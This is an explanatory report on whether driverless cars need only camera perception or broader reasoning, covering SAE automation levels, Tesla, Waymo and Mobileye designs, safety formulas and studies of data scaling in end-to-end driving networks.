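# Camera perception and general reasoning in driverless cars

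## What the question asks and how a driverless car works

A driverless car is a car in which a computer system does all the driving, so that nobody on board has to watch the road or be ready to take the wheel. Fleets of such cars already carry passengers in several American cities. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has the most experience, with more than 200 million fully autonomous miles driven (Waymo, August 2026, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*). The carmaker Tesla began a pilot service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. According to the company's AI chief, its cars had covered a little over 380,000 miles unsupervised by July 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

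Waymo's cars use cameras, two other kinds of sensor and detailed maps, while Tesla's rely on cameras alone. This difference is part of a wider disagreement about what a car needs to drive with nobody ready to take over. Some hold that it only needs to see lanes and objects well enough through cameras. Others hold that it must also understand unusual scenes, or that it needs more sensors and outside help.

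### What Level 4 means

Engineers, regulators and journalists mostly describe driving automation in levels from 0 to 5. The levels come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. The standard classifies a system by how the system and a person divide the work of driving.

Most of that work is the dynamic driving task, the standard's term for steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. The task does not include choosing the destination or departure time. The fallback is a separate job. When something in the car fails, or the car leaves the conditions its makers designed it for, a person or system has to resume the driving or bring the car to a safe stop.

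| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person who must be ready | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
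| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 4, the system does all the driving within stated limits and brings the car to safety itself, without a human having to take over. These limits, called the operational design domain, are the places, roads, speeds and weather in which the system is meant to drive. A domain can be very small. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, because almost nothing unexpected can get in front of them.

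A claim that a design "can reach Level 4" therefore means little until the domain is known. The level also doesn't measure quality or certify that a car is safe. Manufacturers assign it according to what they intend the system to do, and SAE International states that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. The debate over whether cameras are enough for Level 4 is mainly about whether a camera-only car (one without lidar or radar) can do all the driving safely across a domain wide enough to be useful, such as a city in ordinary weather.

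The safe stop is loosely defined too. SAE calls it the minimal risk condition, which the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes as basically where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. Pulling onto the shoulder qualifies, and in some circumstances so does stopping in the lane. The definition therefore allows a car to handle difficult situations by stopping, but a car that stops too often, or in front of a fire station, drives poorly whatever its automation level. Stopping also helps only when the system detects that something is wrong, so a car that misreads a scene with full confidence will keep going.

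Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers work with the J3016 levels and found a gap between what the standard provides and what these groups understand and need. J3016 remains the common vocabulary, and the study concluded that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise.

### One blocked road

Suppose a woman is crossing town by car and a crew has dug up her lane without notice. Cones close off the lane, and a worker is waving traffic through on the wrong side of the road.

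If her car has a Level 2 system, she is still the driver. Tesla sells one under the name Full Self-Driving (Supervised). *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as capable of carrying out the entire driving task to a chosen destination while the driver monitors it. It may well steer past the cones, but she has to watch it, and if it heads for the trench she must steer away at once. The system may not warn her. Some in the industry call such products "L2++", but SAE rejects qualified and fractional levels because what matters is who has to be ready to intervene, and at Level 2 that is the driver. A Level 3 system would let her look away from the road. If it needed her to take over, it would ask her to, and it would keep driving for at least several seconds while she did.

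With a Level 4 system she can be asleep. She may not even be able to drive, since Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. It entered service in Austin in September 2026, according to *让人类交出方向盘* on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. The car might work out the diversion for itself, or it might stop and use remote assistance, in which a distant human advises the car but the car still does the driving. SAE gives the example of roadworks, where the remote person supplies a new path around them and the car follows it. If neither works, the car can park and end the trip, which is annoying for her but needs no action from her to keep anyone safe. The plain-language glossary *Driving Automation Definitions* separates features that may need a person to drive "in order to maintain safety" from those that may need one only to reach the destination.

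In remote driving, a distant human steers, brakes and accelerates the car, and SAE does not count this as automation. A system that depends on a remote person to perform the fallback is Level 3, even if nobody is in the car.

People disagree about whether a very good Level 2 system can grow into a Level 4 one. Waymo calls that route "a false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads this as aimed at Tesla, though Waymo names nobody. Waymo has a commercial reason to say so, but its argument is fair. People who supervise a car may smooth over awkward situations without noticing, in which case supervised miles don't show what the system would have done alone.

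### From sensors to steering

The classic design divides driving into a chain of stages, each with its own software. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the sequence, and the blocked-road example shows what each stage passes to the next.

The car uses raw sensor data, often with a stored map, to work out its own position. Perception turns the data into a description of what objects are present, where they are, how fast they are moving, and which parts of the road are free. At the roadworks, this description might include a row of cones, a stationary digger, one adult standing 30 metres ahead and a clear strip on the left. Prediction adds a forecast of where everything that can move will be over the next several seconds. In this example, the adult will probably stay put, and an oncoming van will soon occupy the clear strip. Planning uses the description and the forecast to produce a path for the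 car, with a speed at each point. The car might wait for the van and then pass slowly on the left. Control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Engineers like this arrangement because they can inspect each stage's output, find the fault and replace one part without changing the rest. Its weakness is that the planner can use only what perception passes on. If perception can report "pedestrian" but not "worker waving us through", no later stage can take the gesture into account. Engineers can add a category for road workers and a rule for obeying them, but then they need another rule for a worker who is waving to a friend. Nebot and Berrio Perez consider it impractical to write rules for every such case, because the variety of driving situations is effectively unlimited. In this field, "the long tail" means the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together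 common.

Three kinds of sensor feed the chain.

- Cameras capture colour and lettering, so they can read a street sign or tell a red light from a green one. They do not measure distance directly, and software has to work it out from the images.
- Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and Waymo credits it with capturing 3D shape to the millimetre. It supplies its own light and so works in the dark, but it cannot see what colour a traffic light is showing.
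- Radar measures distance and speed with reflected radio waves, which get through heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view. Its picture is coarse, so it is better at registering that something is approaching than at showing what the thing is.

Newer learned models now replace or supplement parts of the software chain. An end-to-end network is a single neural network trained to turn sensor data into driving actions, without separately engineered stages. A vision-language model (VLM) is trained on images and text and can describe a scene and answer questions about it. A world model predicts how a scene will change, including in response to the car's own actions.

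### From detecting objects to reasoning about scenes

In the 2010s developers focused on detection. Waymo recalls that the early industry built separate modules to find pedestrians, track cars and notice when a light turned green. Progress meant finding lanes and objects more reliably, while downstream rules handled the rest. One exception, cited by Nebot and Berrio Perez, was a 2016 system from the chipmaker Nvidia in which a network learned to steer from camera images alone, though only in fairly simple highway driving.

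The order of topics in a talk by Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, shows the change in progress. His *CVPR'23 WAD Keynote* (2023) began with occupancy grids (3D maps of which small volumes of space are filled, regardless of what fills them), moved on to lanes and objects, and then turned to "learning a general world model". A year later, Tesla replaced its chain, including thousands of lines of hand-written rules, with a single network. By June 2026, Nvidia's *Reinventing Autonomy With Reasoning AI*, the announcement of an industry meeting, described a field-wide shift towards "end-to-end reasoning-driven intelligence". This is partly advertising, since Nvidia sells the hardware and software for that shift, but the companies that run the fleets have also begun to talk about reasoning.

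Waymo and Tesla do not mean the same thing by general-purpose reasoning. Waymo's example is a police officer directing traffic by hand at the site of a collision. The car has to work out what the signals mean in that setting, and Waymo uses a VLM to help. Tesla's version is vaguer and comes second-hand. Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, a digest of a news story, paraphrases Elluswamy as linking the single network to "human-like reasoning" and to "subtle value judgments", such as whether to drive around a puddle. A network could learn the puddle decision by imitating thousands of drivers who faced one. Whether it could learn to interpret the officer's signals that way is much less clear, since collisions with an officer in the road are rare and each is different. In this dispute, general-purpose reasoning means using broad knowledge, not learned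 from driving alone, to work out what an unfamiliar situation calls for. Waymo's example comes close to that, while Tesla's may not need it.

### Two questions and four positions

The dispute is about which sensors a driverless car needs and how much the car has to understand about what they register. Much of the public argument treats the first question, "cameras or lidar?", as the whole dispute. The main positions can be placed in a table with one question along each axis.

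| | Perception with rules | Broad understanding |
|---|---|---|
| **Camera-only** | Better camera perception is enough | One network trained on driving video learns enough; or the car needs general-purpose reasoning, and cameras can feed it |
| **Several sensors** | The car needs extra sensors, maps, checks and remote help (older systems) | The car needs general-purpose reasoning, and several sensors feed it; or the car needs extra sensors, maps, checks and remote help (Waymo in 2026) |

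Two of the positions answer both questions, so each appears in only one cell of the table. One is that better camera perception is enough, and the other is that a single network trained on driving video learns enough. The single-network position, which is Tesla's, belongs on the right because its supporters expect understanding to emerge from enough driving data. A critic who doubts that would move it to the left. The case for general-purpose reasoning appears in both rows because it is compatible with either choice of sensors. The case for extra sensors appears in both columns because it is compatible with either view of understanding. Maps, independent checks and remote human help have no axis of their own. They can make up for weak sensing or weak understanding, so it is hard to tell from a fleet's success alone which of the two its cars do well.

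"Cameras can do it" and "reasoning is needed" can therefore both be true. Human drivers, for example, have no lidar but know what a road crew is. In another of SAE's examples, a Level 4 car stops for an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to go ahead. A lidar would have added little, because the images already contained the necessary information. The software had failed to identify the object as an empty bag and infer that driving over it would do no harm. By contrast, when low sun washes a pedestrian out of the picture, reasoning cannot reliably restore a person the sensors never registered. A driverless car's mistake therefore bears on the choice of sensors if the necessary information was missing from the sensor data, and on the software if the information was there.

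## The case that better camera perception is enough

On this view, driverless cars make mistakes mainly because their description of the scene is wrong or incomplete. People drive by sight and build roads for it, with painted lines, signs and coloured lights, so cameras pick up nearly everything a driver needs. If software can turn the images into an accurate account of where the lanes run, what is on the road and how fast it is moving, ordinary planning rules are enough to keep the car in its lane and at a safe distance, and to make it give way and stop at red lights. Handling rare situations then requires better training data rather than an ability to reason about them.

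Tesla has argued hardest that cameras can supply such a description. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, worked out in detail how formal rules could keep a car safe once it has that description.

### How Tesla and Mobileye made the case

In April 2019 Tesla presented its self-driving plans at an event called Autonomy Day. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, called lidar "a fool's errand" and said that "once you solve vision, it's worthless", according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019). Andrej Karpathy, who led the team that trained Tesla's neural networks, explained why. In *Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*, an unofficial transcript of the talk, he points out that the audience drove there using their eyes, without lasers. The brain can triangulate distance from the views of two eyes, movement provides more views, and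 the familiar sizes of objects help even a single motionless eye.

Karpathy also argued that a driverless car must recognise objects and signs visually even if it has lidar. A few laser points are not enough to tell whether an object on the road is a plastic bag or a tyre, or to read a construction sign. In his view, lidar is a shortcut that allows quick demonstrations but postpones the real problem. This is a good argument for working on vision, but a car that recognises objects very well might still benefit from using lidar to measure their distance directly.

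In May 2021 Tesla stopped fitting forward-facing radar to Model 3 and Model Y cars built for North America. A month earlier, Musk had called radar one of the last "crutches", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Phases Out Radar Sensors, Shifts to Camera-Based Autopilot* (2021). In a post quoted in Engadget's *Tesla starts phasing out radar sensors in favor of vision-only Autopilot*, he argued that cameras carry vastly more data per second than radar, so radar had to add enough useful signal to justify the work of integrating it. Tesla warned that some Autopilot features would be limited during the change, according to Electrek. The company also did without detailed maps. Karpathy considered them impossible to keep up to date at scale, but conceded that driving by vision alone is technically harder, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021).

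Mobileye's contribution was a formal model for planning called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where its view is limited, and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. A car that follows these rules can still be in a crash, but it should never cause one if its sensing is right.

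In one paper, Mobileye put cameras first because they are cheap, have high resolution and capture the texture needed to interpret a scene. The paper also adds a detailed map, radar and lidar, and Mobileye never proposed running a driverless car on cameras alone.

### From images to a drivable scene

To a computer, an image is a grid of brightness values, and software has to find the lane lines in it. At Tesla, people traced the lines with a mouse in one image after another, and training adjusted the network until its lines came close to theirs. Karpathy gives the example of a network trained mostly on straight highways that draws a straight lane on a curved residential street. Engineers have to label many more images of curves, because they cannot simply specify which pixels matter. They have to do the same for wet nights, tunnels, forks and construction sites.

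A planner needs a curve, so the software fits a smooth line to what the network has found. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a lane as a centre line made of straight pieces and arcs, with a width at every point. They can then place any object by its distance along the lane and its distance to the side. If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and a vehicle has stopped 150 metres ahead, a 5-metre error in that vehicle's position is about 3% of the distance. But that error can make the software place the vehicle on the shoulder, where it is harmless, when it is actually in the lane and the car must start braking now, or the reverse.

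For objects, the usual output is a 3D box with a position, size, heading, speed and category. People label these as well, and their choices determine what the car treats as a single object. When Karpathy joined Tesla, its network detected a car with a bicycle on the back as both a car and a bicycle, so the planner could prepare for the bicycle to ride away. Tesla collected similar images from its customers' cars, labelled each as a single car and retrained the network. It did the same for boats, animals and debris. On this view, a large fleet can handle the long tail because it encounters the rare cases and people can then label them, although things nobody has thought to label remain a problem.

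Some training data can be labeled without human work. To teach a network to notice when a car is about to cut in, Tesla gathered recordings of cars cutting in and automatically labeled the moments beforehand. To teach a network to judge distance, it used radar readings to label the boxes drawn around objects in camera images, though it later dropped radar in favor of cameras.

Each camera covers only part of the surroundings, and a lorry may straddle two images. Engineers therefore combine the images into a bird's-eye view, a flat map of the area around the car as seen from above. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFormer*, documented one way of doing this with six cameras:

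1. An image network converts each picture into features, which are numbers that summarise what each patch looks like.
2. The system lays out a map of 200 by 200 cells with the car at the centre. Each cell is about half a metre across, so the map reaches about 51 metres ahead, behind and to each side.
3. The system takes its map from a moment earlier, shifts it to allow for the car's own movement, and uses it to help fill in the new one.
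4. Above each cell it places points at four heights. The known position and angle of every camera determine where those points would appear in the pictures. The system looks up the features around those places and averages them over the cameras that have the cell in view.
5. It goes through steps 3 and 4 six times. Smaller networks then read the finished map and output boxes, lanes and drivable road.

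Cells along one line of sight draw on almost the same patch of the image, so the network has to use other clues to learn how far away an object is.

Li and colleagues trained the system on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes with 1.4 million labelled boxes in ten categories. Each training example also included three moments from the preceding two seconds. In the nuScenes benchmark, a detection counts as correct if its centre is close enough to that of a real object. Half of the overall score is average precision, which measures how well the system finds real objects without reporting false ones. The other half measures accuracy in position, size, heading, speed and attributes, such as whether a car is parked.

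| System | Sensors | Overall score | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint-Voxel | Lidar | 65.5% | 58.0% |
| PointPainting | Lidar and cameras | 58.1% | 46.4% |
| SSN | Lidar | 56.9% | 46.3% |
| BEVFormer | Cameras | 56.9% | 48.1% |
| BEVFormer without earlier frames | Cameras | 49.5% | 43.5% |
| DETR3D | Cameras | 47.9% | 41.2% |

BEVFormer matched one lidar system but remained well behind the best. Using earlier frames cut its average error in speed from 0.84 to 0.38 metres per second, because a single image contains little information about motion. The earlier frames also helped it find objects that were mostly hidden.

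Cameras did worse on a stricter test. Using data from Waymo's cars, Li and colleagues counted a vehicle as found only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least half of the total space the two boxes covered. BEVFormer scored 0.28 out of 1, and a lidar system called PointPillars scored 0.87. Li and colleagues consider this kind of measure too demanding for cameras, because a box of the right size can fail if it is slightly out of place, but they acknowledge that a gap with lidar remains. Camera networks have improved since 2022.

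The score for lanes and road surface is also overlap, which is the area that both the network and the labels mark divided by the area that either marks. BEVFormer reached 80% for road and 26% for lanes. Lane markings are thin, so a line half a metre out of place scores almost nothing.

Boxes fit cars and people better than they fit fallen branches. Occupancy grids avoid this problem because they record only which parts of space are filled. Li and colleagues cite earlier systems that projected a 3D grid of small volumes onto camera images, and occupancy networks work in much the same way. The networks keep the vertical dimension that a bird's-eye view flattens, gather image features for each volume, and output the probability that something fills it. The training labels often come from a car equipped with lidar. Engineers drive it through a scene, merge its successive scans into a dense 3D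 picture, and mark the volumes that contain laser points as filled.

The score again measures overlap. If 100 volumes are filled and the network marks 110, 80 of them correctly, the score is 80 divided by the 130 volumes that are filled or marked, which is 62%. A planner can steer around filled space without knowing what fills it, although it then treats a plastic bag and a rock as equally solid.

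### How little the planner needs

Following another car shows what rules can do with a correct description. RSS starts from the worst case that a driver could reasonably expect. The car ahead brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and may even be speeding up during that moment, before it brakes as well. The safe gap is the distance at which the two still don't touch:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − u² / 2B

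The rear car's speed is v and the front car's is u. The response time is t, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car's minimum braking rate is b, and the front car's maximum braking rate is B. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values to regulators, so the ones here are illustrative. Both cars travel at 15 metres per second, about 34 miles per hour, and the response time is half a second. The values of a, b and B are 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared.

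- During the response time, the rear car covers 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 metres and reaches 16 metres per second.
- It then needs 16² / 10 = 25.6 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 15² / 16 = 14.1 metres.
- The safe gap is 7.75 + 25.6 − 14.1, or about 19.3 metres.

If the gap falls below 19.3 metres, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 5 metres per second squared or harder until the gap is safe again. The planner can apply this rule using two speeds and a distance, without information about what kind of vehicle is ahead or why it might brake. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) expressed the rules for motion along the road in a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, and proved that cars obeying them do not collide.

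The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. It fails if the front car brakes harder than B, but a very high B makes the driverless car too cautious for traffic. With no limit on B, the driverless car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as already stationary and leave a gap of 33 metres in this example.

Better perception makes the calculated gap more accurate. If the system misjudges the front car's speed by 0.38 metres per second, BEVFormer's average error, the gap changes by about 0.7 metres. An older camera system in the same comparison had an average error of 1.43 metres per second, which would change the gap by about 2.6 metres. A margin can cover errors of that size, but it cannot help if the system misses the car ahead, because then there is no gap to calculate.

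But following a car is among the simplest parts of driving, and RSS only limits what a car may do, so something else has to choose a course. Mobileye's planner compares about 10,000 possible manoeuvres, such as overtaking a particular car, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose machine learning for the harder comparisons. At the blocked road in the earlier example, the formulas could keep the car clear of the oncoming van, but they have no term for a worker's wave. The paper includes temporary signs and "police activity" in the description that the planner receives, so the perception system has to work out what an officer wants.

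### When sensors disagree

Part of Tesla's case for removing radar was that a second sensor can make a car worse. "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" Musk asked in April 2021, in a post quoted in *Tesla All In For Computer Vision*. Suppose the radar picks up a harmless metal object while the cameras show a clear road. The car brakes unnecessarily if it follows the radar, but if it always follows the cameras, it doesn't need the radar. Musk concluded that Tesla should put its effort into vision because it was more precise.

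Combining two sensors with a crude rule forces a trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers. Suppose each sensor system raises a false alarm in one hour out of 1,000, misses a real danger equally often, and makes errors independently of the other. A car that brakes when either system raises an alarm will miss a danger only about once in a million hours, but it will have twice as many false alarms as either system alone. A car that brakes only when both agree will have very few false alarms but twice as many misses.

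Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a third system and accept whatever at least two of the three report, which reduces both kinds of error to about three in a million hours. That figure depends on the systems failing independently. If fog made any two of them fail together a hundred times more often than chance would, the rate would be about three in 10,000 hours, and most of the benefit would be lost. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the failures to be different enough. In bad weather, a camera may miss an object, while a lidar's pulses may bounce off particles in the air and make it report an object that isn't there.

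A car can also combine readings from sensors that disagree instead of choosing one. If a camera puts an object at 40 metres, plus or minus 4, and a radar puts it at 44, plus or minus 0.5, a standard weighted average gives 43.9 metres. The car can still use the camera to identify the object. Waymo processes each type of sensor data separately and then fuses the results into one picture, as its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov explains in Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool’s Errand*.

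Disagreement between sensors is a reason to combine them carefully, and only a poor sensor is better left out. Tesla's radar may have been a poor sensor. According to Teslarati, Musk said that vision had become so good that radar was adding more noise than signal. Even if he was right, his claim was about one forward-facing radar and does not extend to lidar or newer, higher-resolution radars.

### Eyes and a brain

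The comparison with human drivers is the most persuasive part of the case. Millions of people drive every day without lidar, so visible light alone must carry enough information for driving at a human level. Dolgov accepts this, and calls cameras a very reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching human performance. But Dolgov argues that a driverless fleet should be far safer than people, and that with weak sensing the safety gains level off too early. Tesla's supporters can reply that a computer never gets drunk, tired or distracted, so it could drive better than people even if it saw no better than they do. Both points about the choice of sensors are reasonable. Measurements are needed to determine whether cameras match human eyes in glare or darkness.

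The comparison with human drivers gives much weaker support to the claim that perception is enough. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* summarizes Tesla's reasoning as the idea that a car with enough cameras and computing power can do what people do with "their eyeballs and a brain". But besides locating lanes and objects, the brain supplies knowledge, such as that a child may follow a ball into the road. If the human example shows that cameras can replace lidar, it equally shows that good driving draws on a great deal of understanding.

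Karpathy's own examples also suggest that perception would have to include judging what people intend. In the talk, he asks whether a cyclist glancing back is about to merge, and whether a pedestrian looking at a phone will step into the lane. As he says, only an image could reveal the glance or the phone, but representing the person as a box with a position and a speed does not answer either question. If perception includes judging intentions, the claim that better perception is enough is almost impossible to deny, because most of the understanding counts as perception. If it covers only lanes, boxes and filled space, the claim is clear and testable, but probably too strong for a city, where intentions and gestures matter all the time.

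### Who holds the position in 2026

Tesla came close to holding this view in full between 2019 and 2023, before a single network replaced its hand-written planning rules. Even then, the rules did not do all the planning. By the 2019 event, Tesla had trained a network on the paths its customers drove, and the cars used its predictions to get around cloverleaf junctions. Elluswamy, Tesla's AI chief, still argues that cameras are enough because humans drive with their eyes, but he now describes self-driving as an AI problem rather than a sensor problem, according to Cryptopolitan's *Waymo rejects Tesla's cameras-only approach, pushes for higher safety standards* (2026).

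Tesla's forecasts for the original approach were badly wrong. Musk expected robotaxis with nobody in them in 2020, and the Austin pilot began in 2025. "Solving vision" clearly took much longer than Tesla expected and may not be finished, though the delay doesn't show that cameras cannot do the job. The Austin service stops at 11pm, and in October 2026 Musk said the main obstacle to running later was the difficulty of seeing pets in the dark (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). That fits the view that perception is the hard part, but it also means Tesla's cameras and software are not yet good enough at it.

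Mobileye, unlike Tesla, has kept hand-written rules. A 2025 post listed on its *Physical AI* page still divides driving into sensing, planning and acting, with one or more dedicated models for each. The company has filmed test cars driving on cameras alone, but I-Connect007's *Mobileye AVs Now Driving with Full Sensing Suite* describes a robotaxi design that pairs the camera system with an independent one using lidar and radar. The driverless Volkswagen vans that use Mobileye's technology carry 13 cameras, nine lidars and five radars, according to Mobility Engineering's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033*. Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* reports that more than 100 of these vans are in pilot programmes. Because Mobileye does not rely on cameras alone for driverless cars, neither company still combines camera-only perception with hand-written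 rules in them.

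## The case that one network trained on driving video learns enough

Tesla, which replaced its hand-written driving rules with a single network, argues that engineers don't need to add an understanding of road scenes separately. Good drivers act on that understanding, so a network that learns to match their driving closely enough will learn as much of it as driving requires.

Elluswamy made this case at two computer-vision conferences, in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) and *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). The London company Wayve and the American firm comma.ai, whose driver-assistance software requires the driver to keep watching the road, also train end-to-end networks. Wayve's software can also use radar and lidar, so the argument for one network does not depend on using cameras alone.

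Language models are the precedent for this approach. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua explain in *Are We on the Edge of a ChatGPT Moment for Autonomous Driving* that a language model first learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text, and engineers then refine it using people's rankings of its answers. These models learned grammar and facts through prediction, without engineers writing them in. Tesla hopes that predicting a good driver's next action will work similarly.

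### From two billion inputs to two outputs

In a post on X, which appears in translation in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), Elluswamy estimates how much data the network has to digest. He counts each patch of 5 by 5 pixels as one token, the unit in which a network takes in data. Seven cameras each record 5-megapixel images 36 times a second, and the network may need 30 seconds of history, for instance to keep track of who reached a junction first:

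7 × 36 × 30 × 5,000,000 / 25 ≈ 1.5 billion tokens

He rounds the total to about two billion input tokens, including sound, navigation maps and the car's own motion. The output is roughly two tokens, the next steering command and the next acceleration. These figures illustrate the problem and do not describe Tesla's exact configuration.

The network learns from recordings of people driving, a method called imitation learning. It receives the video up to a given moment and outputs a steering angle and an acceleration. The training software compares these with what the driver did and slightly adjusts every layer to reduce the difference, then repeats this over a huge number of recordings. Because the adjustment includes the layers that process pixels, the network can learn to use any visual detail that helps, including details that engineers have no category for. In an earlier talk in February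 2026, also called *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy joked that the older chain of separate stages would need a "chicken leg detector" to work out whether a bird was about to cross.

Recordings also contain preferences that are hard to write down. For example, a driver can brake early and gently or late and hard, and the better choice depends on the speed and the situation.

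Elluswamy says the fleet does 500 years' worth of driving, and according to the X post that is a daily figure. It comes to about 4.4 million hours a day, far more than Tesla could store, and most of it is uneventful, so software picks out the useful moments. Some triggers look for particular events, such as a fire engine crossing. Others look for large mismatches between the network's prediction and what happened, which show what the network has not yet learned.

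Tesla can also use reinforcement learning, in which the network drives in a simulator and training strengthens the choices that lead to good results, such as a long run without a collision. Elluswamy presents Tesla's learned simulator as suitable for this, but gives no figure for how much of the finished network's skill comes from it.

The same network can produce other outputs besides driving commands. It can mark vehicles, traffic lights and road edges, or answer questions in words. It can also reconstruct the scene in 3D as thousands of soft coloured blobs called Gaussians, in about 220 milliseconds. Elluswamy says engineers can think of all these outputs as "reasoning traces". That is a broad use of the term, because a 3D reconstruction describes a scene without drawing any conclusion from it. One of his demonstrations comes closer to ordinary reasoning, because the network concludes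 in words that cones are blocking the road ahead and the car needs a different route.

### The puddle, the chicken, the spinning car and China

In the first of Elluswamy's examples, a large puddle covers the car's side of a two-way road. The car can see far ahead and nothing is coming, so it goes around the puddle through the oncoming lane. He calls this a "tiny trolley problem" because two reasonable rules (avoid puddles, stay out of the oncoming lane) conflict and the answer depends on the whole scene. The example shows why a long list of fixed rules is awkward, but not that a single network is necessary, since a conventional chain with a learned planner could make the same trade-off if its perception output included puddles and visibility.

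The clip also doesn't show what the network responded to. The blogger qwagrox points out that it may have learned to steer away from large, dark, reflective patches, in which case it might swerve just as readily around a sheet of black plastic. A useful test would be to show the car the same puddle just before a blind bend. If it stayed in its lane, it would be taking visibility into account.

In the second example, a group of chickens crosses the road and the car waits for the last one before moving off. In a companion clip, geese stand still in the way of an empty car, which backs up and goes around them. Elluswamy says the car "understood the intent" of the chicken. The network evidently distinguishes birds that are crossing from birds that are not, and nobody wrote a rule for either. But a simpler policy of waiting for things that move towards the car's path and going around things that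 stay still would produce the same behaviour. The car's response to a bird standing still at the kerb, about to cross, would distinguish the two explanations.

In the most impressive case, a car ahead of the Tesla spins out on a wet highway, slides away from the Tesla's lane, hits a barrier and bounces back. The Tesla starts braking before the car hits the barrier, at roughly 4 metres per second squared according to Elluswamy. Two seconds of braking at that rate cuts its speed by about 18 miles per hour. A planner that only extended the other car's current path would have found no conflict, because that path led away from the Tesla's lane.

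Elluswamy concludes that the network predicted the crash and the rebound. It may have, or it may have learned that a car turning unusually fast is a reason to brake. His own February account begins by noting that the car was rotating faster than a lane change requires. The difference hardly matters for safety in this clip, but it would in a scene where the danger had no such familiar sign.

The last example is Tesla's software in China, which handles narrow mountain roads and, in one clip, reverses a long way to let an oncoming car pass. According to Elluswamy, the first version released there had "literally zero China data". This is good evidence that the network has not just memorised American streets. But Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that Tesla was training on publicly available internet videos of Chinese streets, so "zero" probably refers to recordings from Tesla's own cars.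 Much of driving is also the same everywhere, including how vehicles move and how much room they need. Local signs and customs are a harder test of understanding, and a few successful drives are little evidence of how often the software got those wrong.

### What more data buys

If understanding emerges from data, driving should keep improving as the data grows. Three industrial research teams have measured whether it does: Waymo in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, with partner institutes, in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Each team ran open-loop tests, which compare the network's path with a human driver's path in a recording,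 and closed-loop tests, in which the network drives in a simulator and its actions change what happens next.

| Study | Input | Driving data | Open-loop result | Closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Positions of road users, road layout, traffic lights | 447,000 hours | Improves, with signs of flattening | Failures fall as training computation grows |
| Naumann and colleagues | Camera images | 16 to 8,192 hours | Improves ever more slowly | No gain beyond 256 hours |
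| Zheng and colleagues | Camera images and lidar | Up to about 30,000 hours | Doubling the data cuts the error by about 12% | Uneven, with slowing gains in safety |

The Waymo team trained 84 models to take five seconds of traffic history and predict how eight road users, including Waymo's own car, would move over the next 11 seconds. All the recordings came from human safety drivers. The prediction error fell roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation cut it by a similar proportion. The best use of ten times the computation was to train a model about 4.3 times as large on about 2.8 times as many examples.

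Baniodeh and colleagues then had the models drive through simulated 30-second scenes. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell with scale here too, which is the best published support for Tesla's general bet.

The best Waymo models were also about 50 times smaller than a language model trained with the same amount of computation. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving may require less stored knowledge and more spatial reasoning than language does. That would support Tesla's argument. But the average error mostly reflects ordinary driving, so it could easily hide a need for broad knowledge in rare scenes.

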